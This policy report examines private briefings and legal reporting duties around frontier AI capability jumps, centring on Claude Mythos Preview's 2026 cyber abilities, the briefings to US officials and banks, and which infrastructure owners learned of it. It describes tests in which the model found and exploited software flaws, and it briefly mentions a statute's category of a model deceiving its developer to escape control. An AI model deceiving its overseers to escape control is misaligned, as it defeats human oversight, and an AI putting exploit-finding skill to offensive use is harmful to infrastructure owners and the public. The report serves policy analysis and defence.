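# Private Briefings and Legal Duties to Report Jumps in Frontier AI Capability

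## What a capability jump is and how a warning about it can travel

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence model that is among the most capable in existence. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, which write text and computer code, reason through problems and operate other software. Sometimes a new model can do something its predecessors could not, such as break into well-defended computers. A capability jump is a marked rise of this kind that testing reveals and that creates a risk before any harm has occurred. The developer may then brief officials privately, may be legally required to report the finding, or may tell nobody. What it does matters a great deal to infrastructure owners, because an attacker with a similar model could use it to attack them. These owners are the public and private bodies that run essential services such as banks,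 hospitals, power grids and water systems.

Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "near the limit", and they have often used computing power. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI safety statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Training compute is a rough guide to ability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower. Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan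 (2026), explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code, among other things. A model could therefore gain a dangerous skill in that later stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same. Developers have to test a model on tasks to find out what it can do.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The testers put a program and its source code in a container, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and told the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. If it found one, it wrote a report with an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. The team also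 tested the model and an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The team then ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, and Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

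Anthropic ran these tests on its own model, but the comparison with the older model makes the jump hard to dismiss. Anthropic could also learn of the jump without an attack taking place. Carlini and colleagues add that the company did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer may therefore be unable to tell officials in advance which ability will appear, or when.

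Developers also don't always learn of a jump on a single day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, mentions early signs during training that the model would be very capable. Staff began using a first version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, and Anthropic announced the model publicly six weeks later. A law that starts a deadline when the developer "knows" would have to define when in that sequence the developer knew.

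### Incidents, vulnerabilities and capabilities

An incident is an event in which harm or an intrusion has occurred, such as a criminal getting into a hospital's network. A vulnerability is a flaw in one product. For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. A capability is a general ability to find or exploit many flaws. The search that uncovered the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

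OpenBSD has since patched the vulnerability, which closes it on every machine whose owner installs the patch. But the model still has the capability to find vulnerabilities in other programs, and another company's model may soon have it too. Someone reporting an incident can name a victim and a date, and someone reporting a vulnerability can name a product and the company that must repair it, but someone reporting a capability may have none of these details.

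This is why a law written for incidents can miss a capability altogether. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) for federal cybersecurity law describe an "incident" as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority. A model that writes exploits inside a sealed container on its developer's own machines falls outside that definition because it jeopardises nobody's system. The definition of "security vulnerability" comes closer, since it covers any attribute of software that could help to defeat a security control, and a model is software. But the term ordinarily means a weakness in the target of an attack, and a definition alone does not oblige anyone to report.

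The reporting duty in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022) provisions is narrower still. It falls on the organisation that "experiences" an incident, and it excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger systems. The duty will begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the cyber defence of US critical infrastructure, issues a final rule. In September 2026 the rule was still only a proposal. Covington's *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026) explains that the proposed rule defines a reportable incident by four criteria, all of which concern impact. A water company would have to report an attack on its pumps, but a laboratory that had watched a model learn to attack such pumps a month earlier would have no duty to report it, because the laboratory had not experienced an incident.

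In the findings of California's AI statute, legislators wrote that timely reporting enables the government to respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. Yet three of the four kinds of event that developers must report, which the statute calls "critical safety incidents", require actual harm in the form of death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, which concerns the model's behavior rather than its abilities. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some categories to events that "actually result in harm" and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". The statute addresses abilities elsewhere, by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due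 every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, so a discovery made just after one summary could wait until the next.

One good reason to prefer harm as the test is that people can usually agree on whether it has happened. Many of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, independently complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. ("Dual-use" here means useful for both attack and defence.) Under a vague duty, companies that fear liability may report everything and swamp the officials who read the reports, while companies unsure of their legal protection may report too little. The Firefox comparison suggests that a precise test is possible for at least some cyber skills, but it is harder to say where the line would fall for an ability such as acting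 autonomously over long periods.

### From the laboratory to the infrastructure owner

The same proposal lays out a route for a warning. The "finder" who discovers the ability is usually the developer, but may be an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder reports to a "coordinator", preferably a government office, which sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders" who can act on them. This route is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a security researcher privately tells a product's maker about a flaw and allows time for a repair before publishing.

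*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which a company finds, partway through a training run, that its model can autonomously discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who tells CISA. CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then work with the company to find and patch flaws across several sectors, so when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. This outcome depends on everyone acting promptly, but the paper noted in 2024 that nobody faced a deadline for reporting such abilities and that the US government had no primary clearinghouse for the reports. It also listed reasons people might not report what they found, including companies' fear that officials would leak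 trade secrets and the non-disclosure agreements that bound many employees.

Several agencies share the work. Government AI testing institutes examine models, sometimes before release, and can confirm or dispute what a developer has found. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK has the AI Security Institute. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, judges how serious a model's cyber abilities are. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models pass a classified threshold and so become "covered frontier models".

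CISA is the link to the people who run essential services. It works with Sector Risk Management Agencies, the federal departments with expertise in a particular sector, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Treasury for banking. Some of these also regulate their sector and can order changes, whereas CISA mostly advises private owners. Once the cyber reporting law is in force, CISA will have 24 hours to share an incident report with the relevant sector agencies. That deadline covers only sharing between federal offices, so the information would still need at least one more step to reach the owner of a small waterworks.

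The last step needs staff. Axios reported in *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* that the federal government usually coordinates between large technology vendors and utilities, and that the administration had cut CISA's resources in the year before April 2026. Jake Braun, a former White House deputy cyber director, told Axios that meetings with industry are usually wasted unless officials behind the scenes turn them into policy analysis and talk to the operators. A developer can also warn organisations directly, which is faster but reaches only those it thinks of.

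### Warnings, access and fixes

An owner at the end of this route may receive different kinds of help. The simplest is a warning that attackers may soon be able to do something new. It need not identify any flaw, and it takes almost no effort to send. A utility that receives one can disconnect equipment from the internet, watch its network more closely or bring forward repairs it had put off. Without details, though, its managers may not know which to do first.

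Access means permission to use the model itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Mythos Preview for defensive security work. An owner with access can search its own systems for flaws, including custom software that no outside researcher is likely to examine. This may now take less skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Repairing the flaws still takes people who know the system and can take it out of service.

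A fix is a patch or other repair for a particular flaw, normally issued by the product's maker. It protects any owner who installs it, even one who has never heard of the model. Fixes can be slow to arrive. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, in part because human experts were checking the most severe reports before sending them on. Installation adds further delay in places like waterworks. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that patching the devices that run physical equipment is not as easy as an ordinary software update. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn known flaws that many users had not yet patched into exploits. An owner who installs a fix late may therefore be worse off in the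 meantime.

The executive order of June 2026 directs CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It separately directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Neither provision mentions simply warning owners about what a new model can do.

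### Five questions for every case

A private briefing is a voluntary, unpublished account of a model's abilities that a developer gives to officials, or that officials give to chosen companies. A notification duty is a legal obligation to report specified events or knowledge to a named body by a deadline. The two can be compared using five questions.

1. Who must speak? It may be the developer, an outside tester, or the owner of a system that has come under attack.
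2. What is the trigger, meaning the event or knowledge that starts the duty?
3. By when must the report arrive? The time between the trigger and the deadline is the reporting clock.
4. Who else is told? Onward warning is the passing of the information to the people and organisations exposed to the risk.
5. What record remains, and what penalty follows silence?

In an invented example, testers at a laboratory called Tarn Labs find on a Monday in March that an unfinished model can take over pump controllers from four manufacturers on a test bench. Tarn's previous model failed every time. Only Tarn knows about the result, but a law on incidents would put the duty to report on Millbrook Water, an invented utility that supplies a town of 40,000 people, and only after an attack. A law aimed at Tarn would need a trigger, which could be Monday's result, a second team's confirmation ten days later,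 or the decision in May to release the model. If the law allowed 72 hours, the report would be due that Thursday under the first trigger and some time in May under the last.

Suppose that Tarn has no legal duty but telephones CISA on the Thursday anyway. CISA tells the Environmental Protection Agency, but the warning never reaches waterworks because nobody has the job of passing it on. Millbrook leaves the remote connection to its pumps open, though it could have cut it that week without a patch or access to the model. In July an intruder using another company's model shuts the pumps down, and investigators want to know who knew of the danger in March. A dated, written report would settle that, and a regulator could then decide whether anyone had broken a duty. Because Tarn only telephoned, the investigators have to rely on what the people on the call remember.

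## The April 2026 briefings on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic told US officials about Claude Mythos Preview before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. On the day of the announcement, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, privately discussed the model's dangers with the heads of five large banks. Nobody has published minutes of any of these conversations. The public knows about them from company statements, interviews, unnamed sources and one accidental leak.

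### From first use to the announcement

The first firm date is 24 February, when Anthropic began using the model widely inside the company. Anthropic held a safety review just before then because, according to the system card, it wanted assurance that the model would not damage its own infrastructure. The review does not show that Anthropic already knew about the model's hacking skills. Anthropic discovered the leap in cyber skills through testing, according to the card, which gives no date for the discovery.

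Anthropic knew about the capability jump by 26 March at the latest. That evening, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported in Fortune that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store. One was a draft announcement in which Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders a head start through early access. Anthropic blamed human error in the set-up of its publishing software, closed the store after Fortune alerted it, and confirmed that a small group of customers was already testing the model. The public first heard of the jump through this accidental leak, 30 days after staff began using the model.

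Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. This is the earliest dated report of the briefings, so the first briefing took place no later than 29 March, and possibly much earlier. Anthropic's own confirmations don't give a more precise date. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, the company said it had briefed senior officials before the launch, including at CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites a source close to the matter who said Anthropic had also briefed "key industry stakeholders".

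About a week before the announcement, Bessent and Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report summarised in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). If Mythos Preview prompted the call, Bessent had known about the model for at least a week when he met the bankers.

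Anthropic published its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), nine days after the Axios report. By then many of the programme's partners had been using the model "for several weeks". The launch partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It is not public whether these companies or the government heard first.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after first wide use |
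|---|---|---|
| Staff begin using an early version widely | 24 February | 0 |
| Testers find the leap in cyber skills | Not public; by 26 March | 30 at most |
| Fortune reports the leak | 26 March | 30 |
| Anthropic first briefs federal officials | Not public; by 29 March | 33 at most |
| Axios reports the private warnings | 29 March | 33 |
| Vance and Bessent question technology chiefs | Exact day not public; about 31 March | About 35 |
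| Partners first use the model | Not public; "several weeks" before 7 April | Unknown |
| Anthropic announces the model | 7 April | 42 |
| Bessent and Powell meet the bank chiefs | 7 April | 42 |

Six weeks is a short time for a company to test a model, organise a defence programme and brief a government, but it was a significant part of the time defenders had. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer at the launch that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would take "something like six months" to catch up at finding bugs. If Stamos was right, nearly a fifth of the time between the model's first use and open-weight models catching up had passed before most infrastructure owners heard anything from Anthropic.

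### What Anthropic found and why it held the model back

Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the OpenBSD flaw, the company described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have patched all of these flaws.

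For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. The hashes are dated evidence of what Anthropic knew about particular flaws, and they keep the details from attackers. Anthropic published nothing comparable about what it had told officials.

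Anthropic withheld general release because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. It expected other developers to reach this level before long, so a restricted release could only give defenders time to make repairs. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less risky model.

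According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The card's account of the decision mentions only the company's test findings. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a larger role for the government. He said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The leaked draft supports the company's version because it shows that Anthropic already planned a restricted release by 26 March, but officials may have heard about the model before then.

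Some officials doubted Anthropic's motives. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were in court. One administration official told Axios that the company was using "fear tactics" to find "friendly ears in the government" (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Anthropic did stand to gain from impressing officials, but maintainers would not have issued patches if the flaws were not real.

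In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives raised a more technical doubt in a letter to the administration. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The signatories wanted the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, which gave them a reason to play down the difference between those models and others. If they were right, the case for an early warning would be stronger, because attackers could use other models without waiting for Mythos Preview.

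Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained why the company had spoken to the administration: "Our position is the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026). He argued that private companies were building things that affect national security as well as the economy, and that the government needed new ways to work with them. He also promised to brief officials on the next models. This is a company policy that Anthropic can change, and it has no stated trigger or reporting deadline. The briefings also did not guarantee access to the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still could not use it two weeks after the launch.

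### The meeting at the Treasury

Five bank chief executives came to the Treasury's headquarters in Washington on 7 April, according to Bloomberg's sources: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. JPMorgan probably needed the warning least, since it was the only one of the six banks that Anthropic had named as a launch partner.

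Regulators class all six banks as systemically important, which means that trouble at any of them could threaten the wider financial system. Their heads were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest US banks, when the call from the Treasury reached them, according to a CNBC report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*. The date may therefore have depended as much on the forum's schedule as on any official judgement about how soon the banks needed to know.

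Accounts of what Bessent and Powell said differ in emphasis. Bloomberg's sources described an urgent meeting, called at short notice, to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some said Powell's presence signalled concern for the whole financial system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Hassett told Fox News the two men had gone "through the cyber risks". Cyber Daily, citing Bloomberg, reported that they had encouraged the banks to use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities.

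Bessent made the meeting sound more routine. "It wasn't really to sound the alarm, it got overdramatized," he said on 13 April in an interview published in Semafor's *Exclusive / Bessent* (2026). He said the chief executives "happened to be in town" and he wanted their thoughts on the way forward. But in the same interview he said that both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had increased, which suggests the meeting was more than a casual conversation.

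A bank would respond differently to a warning, a request for its opinion and a suggestion to try a product. None of these press accounts mentions officials giving a bank a list of flaws in its own systems. Bloomberg noted that Anthropic's published examples did not specifically concern financial institutions. The closest was a browser exploit that could let an attacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

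Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, writes that the meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement" in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. "No public statement" goes too far, because Hassett confirmed the meeting on television three days later and Bessent discussed it on stage three days after that. The evidence better supports a narrower claim that officials disclosed little. The Treasury did not answer reporters' questions, the Federal Reserve declined to comment, and neither Hassett nor Bessent explained what the banks were supposed to do. Canada's finance ministry was more open about a similar meeting with banks on 10 April. A spokesperson told Reuters that it had taken place and that Anthropic's model had come up.

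An outsider also can't rule out a written record, because anyone in the room may have taken notes. The Federal Reserve publishes its chair's appointments. For example, *Chair Powell's calendar* (2026) for May lists a 40-minute meeting with Solomon and names the room, but not the subject. A similar entry for 7 April would confirm the time and the guests, but not what anyone said.

### Legal exposure from an unrecorded warning

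Shah argues that the bankers came away from the Treasury with information that others could later use against them, but no document showing what they had heard. If one of the banks then suffered a serious breach, a court would have to reconstruct the warning from memories and press reports. Shah thinks the warning could matter in such a case to directors' duties, disclosure to investors, and the standard of reasonable security.

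Under Delaware company law, directors must make a good-faith effort to maintain a system that brings the company's most serious risks to their attention, and they must act on the red flags it raises. These duties come from *In re Caremark* and the later *Marchand v. Barnhill*. If directors fail in them, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and the directors may be personally liable. Shah suggests that a warning from the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair could be such a red flag, but acknowledges that no court has decided the point.

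This seems plausible, since few sources carry more authority with a bank. But as Shah describes the rule, liability follows from a sustained failure to monitor or to respond. A board that discussed the warning and chose a modest response would probably not be liable, even if the response later proved inadequate. The claim would be stronger against a board that never heard about the meeting because its chief executive didn't pass the warning on. The fault would then lie in the bank's own reporting system, and a Treasury document might not have fixed it.

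A 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity risks and describe how their boards oversee them. A risk is material, broadly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Shah worries that a bank's lawyers cannot judge whether its disclosures need updating if nobody recorded what the chief executive heard. Investors might later complain that the bank had kept a known danger from them.

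This step is difficult because investors already knew so much. Anthropic published its findings on the day of the meeting, and the press reported the meeting itself within days. A complaint would be much stronger if officials had told a chief executive something nonpublic, such as a weakness in that executive's bank. Without a record, neither side could easily prove whether officials had done so.

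The standard of reasonable security comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair business practices. Shah reads *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* as extending this ban to companies whose security is weaker than is reasonable given what they know. A warning from two top officials adds to what a bank knows, so the bank would have to do more to meet the standard.

For banks, this is the weakest part of the argument. The essay does not mention that the Act exempts banks from the commission's powers under Section 5. Other companies in a banking group may not share that protection, and a customer suing a bank could still ask the court to adopt the *Wyndham* standard, as Shah suggests. The customer would then have to show that heeding the warning would have prevented the breach. That would be difficult if the attacker had used a previously unknown flaw, but easier if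 the bank had left a published patch uninstalled for months or had let an intruder move freely between systems.

Lawyers who advised companies at the time did not treat the meeting as creating new duties. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo from the following week, relies on news reports for its account of the meeting. It urges companies in general to install patches faster, check their software suppliers, restrict access to their systems and improve their detection of intruders, and adds that none of these measures is new. A bank that the Treasury left out could have worked out the same advice, since the law firm did so without attending the meeting. The five banks differ in that a plaintiff could prove their chief executives heard the warning in person.

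Shah's argument about evidence is stronger, although it overstates the banks' helplessness. Nothing obvious prevented a chief executive from dictating a memo that afternoon and sending it to the board. But five banks might write five different memos, and the officials would have no chance to correct them. Shah wants regulators to issue guidance requiring a written summary, but anticipates that officials may prefer to leave no written record, because opposing lawyers can demand documents in court and a document can limit a regulator's later choices. Shah replies that the banks' lawyers will interpret the warning anyway, without input from the people who gave it.

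Under this argument, only those who received the warning risk liability. None of these doctrines, as Shah applies them, would hold Anthropic or the officials responsible for telling too few people or telling them too late. A cautious executive might therefore decide that it is safer to miss such a meeting.

### What Congress heard about the classified systems

Congress also got some of its information from an unrecorded conversation. On 11 June, 65 days after the announcement, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate banking committee hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, published by International Business Times UK, says Rudd told him in a private briefing. Rudd was describing an authorised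 exercise on government networks, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. Warner cited it to argue for faster testing of frontier models before release.

Twelve days later an official speaking anonymously gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the test through Project Glasswing, and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours. That did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Warner's words describe a considerably more serious result, in which the model had already broken into most of the systems.

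The two accounts do not directly contradict each other. The official did not rule out that the model exploited the flaws later, and the published remarks do not cover how many systems it examined. Warner was repeating a conversation from memory in support of a policy he favoured, and he or Rudd may have simplified "found a way in" to "broke in". The anonymous official drew the more careful technical distinction, but had a reason to reassure the public about the security of classified networks. It is safest to conclude only what both accounts support, that the model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours.

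The NSA did not confirm a breach, though some people online claimed it had. Both the agency and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press. The date of the test is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Bessent and Powell knew the result when they spoke to the bankers on 7 April.

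## Which infrastructure owners were told and which were not

Anyone who followed the news after 7 April 2026 could learn that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into computers. Beyond the news, some infrastructure owners heard about the model in private, some could run it on their own systems, and many got only the patches that software makers issued. The published list of Project Glasswing partners is a poor guide to who knew what, because it names a minority of the organisations that had the model, and an owner missing from it could still hear from an official, a trade association or a supplier.

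### CISA and the government's own technology chiefs

Anthropic briefed CISA before launching Mythos Preview, but the agency was not among the 40 or more organisations that first received the model and could not use it until June. By late April the NSA was using it and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing it, according to Axios. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic cannot by itself explain why CISA lacked access, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed the agency's efforts to get the model.

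CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June, nine weeks after the launch, according to two unnamed people in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. One of them, a US official, said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not yet set clear parameters for using it.

Security teams at essential services have often relied on CISA for threat intelligence and for help deciding what to fix first. Without access to Mythos, CISA could repeat what Anthropic had told it, but could not check the claims or test the model on the kinds of software that utilities run. It could still have sent owners a general warning. In mid-April, the agency declined to discuss Mythos with Axios.

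CISA also had fewer people to pass on a warning. It had lost more than a third of its workforce by April, and President Trump had proposed cutting up to $707 million more from its budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, raised the cuts in a letter to Bessent on 3 June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She pointed out that CISA scans banks' internet-facing systems for weaknesses and gives them confidential feedback, and argued that a smaller agency could do less of this. She also asked whether the Treasury had studied how the cuts affected its own work with banks. Warren opposes the administration's wider programme of bank deregulation, and she gives no example of a bank that missed a warning because of the cuts. But the scans matter for small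 institutions, which are less likely to have their own security teams.

Tatyana Bolton, who directs a coalition of companies that protect industrial equipment, told Axios that the national cyber director's office in the White House should help infrastructure organisations that lacked the resources to defend themselves. Axios also noted that security firms specialising in critical infrastructure did not seem well represented in the first release of the model. A utility's usual security contractor might therefore have known no more than the utility did.

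Federal agencies' chief information officers, who run the networks that hold government emails and employee records, had similar complaints. Five people familiar with their concerns spoke to the news site Nextgov/FCW, whose report Defense One published as *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. "Nobody briefed us," one said, and blamed "zero communication" from the national cyber director's office. Another described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic.

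Anthropic nevertheless held its own briefings for these officers in early May, about a month after the launch. The complaint is therefore best understood as one about the White House, and does not prove that the officers knew nothing until June. Some of them wanted the model, while others wanted instructions for using it. One of the five cautioned that agencies would still have to validate any flaws the model flagged, and said the cyber director's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. Several officers had stopped waiting and were working with private companies to patch their networks faster. Anthropic had briefed the government by the end of March, but the White House had apparently not passed the warning on to at least some of these officers.

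### Large banks, small banks and credit unions

Large banks got more help than any other group of owners outside the technology industry. Their chief executives heard about the risks at the Treasury on 7 April, and JPMorgan Chase had access to the model as a launch partner. By May, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access too, according to a Reuters report carried in ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*. The report doesn't list Wells Fargo, whose chief executive also attended the meeting, but Reuters relied on sources and company executives, so its list may be incomplete.

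Even experts needed time to learn to use the model. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a security company in the programme, said his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use it before looking for bugs. A small bank would find it hard to spare the staff for this. An official at a community bank in the Midwest told ProSight, a banking industry publication, that the biggest institutions "have their own systems and resources to take on the issue".

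For almost six weeks, large banks in Glasswing could not tell smaller banks about the flaws they found with the model, because Anthropic had required participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, it emerged on about 18 May that Anthropic had freed participants to share their findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, published a letter the same day asking for this change. He argued that a large organisation with access should be free to warn smaller ones that run the same systems, and gave hospitals and utilities as examples.

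The agreement evidently did not stop software makers from repairing their own products. On 21 April Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by the model. On 13 May the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 vulnerabilities; it normally publishes fewer than five a month. The agreement was more harmful before a patch existed. If JPMorgan had found a flaw in a program that a community bank also used, it could not formally have told that bank to disconnect the program until a patch was available. JPMorgan may now do so, but American Banker does not describe any obligation to.

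The Independent Community Bankers of America, the small banks' trade association, told its members that by 15 April, soon after the launch, it had contacted Glasswing members, the Treasury and the White House (ICBA, 2026). It had also set up an advisory group of nearly 100 bankers from 39 states. These contacts make it hard to argue that community banks as a group were unaware of the model, although the association did not reveal what the officials had said. By 11 June, the small banks' main complaint was about access and help. In a statement that day for a Senate hearing, the association said it hoped the president's new executive order would bring "equitable access" to federal AI security resources (ICBA, 2026).

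Regulators also heard that complaint from larger banks. The Federal Reserve's vice chair said that banks of all sizes were concerned about access to the model, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage, according to a Reuters report published by techpartner.news, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

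US financial regulators could have helped the smaller banks by publishing what they expected of every bank, but American Banker found in May that none had. Warren's letter describes a related problem with supervision. Under a rule that two bank regulators had proposed, examiners could act on a cyber weakness only if it was "likely" to do material harm to a bank's finances. That would be hard to show for a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

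Less is on the public record about credit unions, which are member-owned and offer similar services to banks. The *Cybersecurity and Credit Union System Resilience Report* (2026) from their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, lists four cybersecurity alerts and notices that the agency sent between May 2025 and April 2026. None concerned Mythos, and the latest two went out on 1 April, six days before the launch. The report discusses AI mainly as a tool for phishing and fraud. The regulator may have sent something in May or later, and credit unions can also join the financial sector's information-sharing centre. More than 300 credit unions use CISA's scanning services, so the cuts at CISA could affect them directly.

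### Water, hospitals and electricity

Owners in many sectors belong to an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which collects security warnings and passes them to its members. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, published its notice *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) on 16 April, nine days after the model's launch, and marked it as free for anyone to share. It told utilities that the model sped up familiar attacks and did not create a new kind. It singled out water and pipelines as at notable risk because they rely on old industrial equipment. It recommended a Cloud Security Alliance briefing for practical steps, which the industry body had produced within days with help from more than 60 experts and 250 security chiefs.

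WaterISAC drew this notice from public material, which shows that a sector body can produce a useful warning without access to the model. Officials may still have briefed it privately, since a confidential briefing would be unlikely to appear in a public notice. When Anthropic released a related model in June, WaterISAC's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* advised utilities not to treat it as a separate emergency. It recommended a CISA directive, issued the previous day, on deciding which security updates to install first. The directive binds only federal agencies, so water utilities could follow its method but did not have to.

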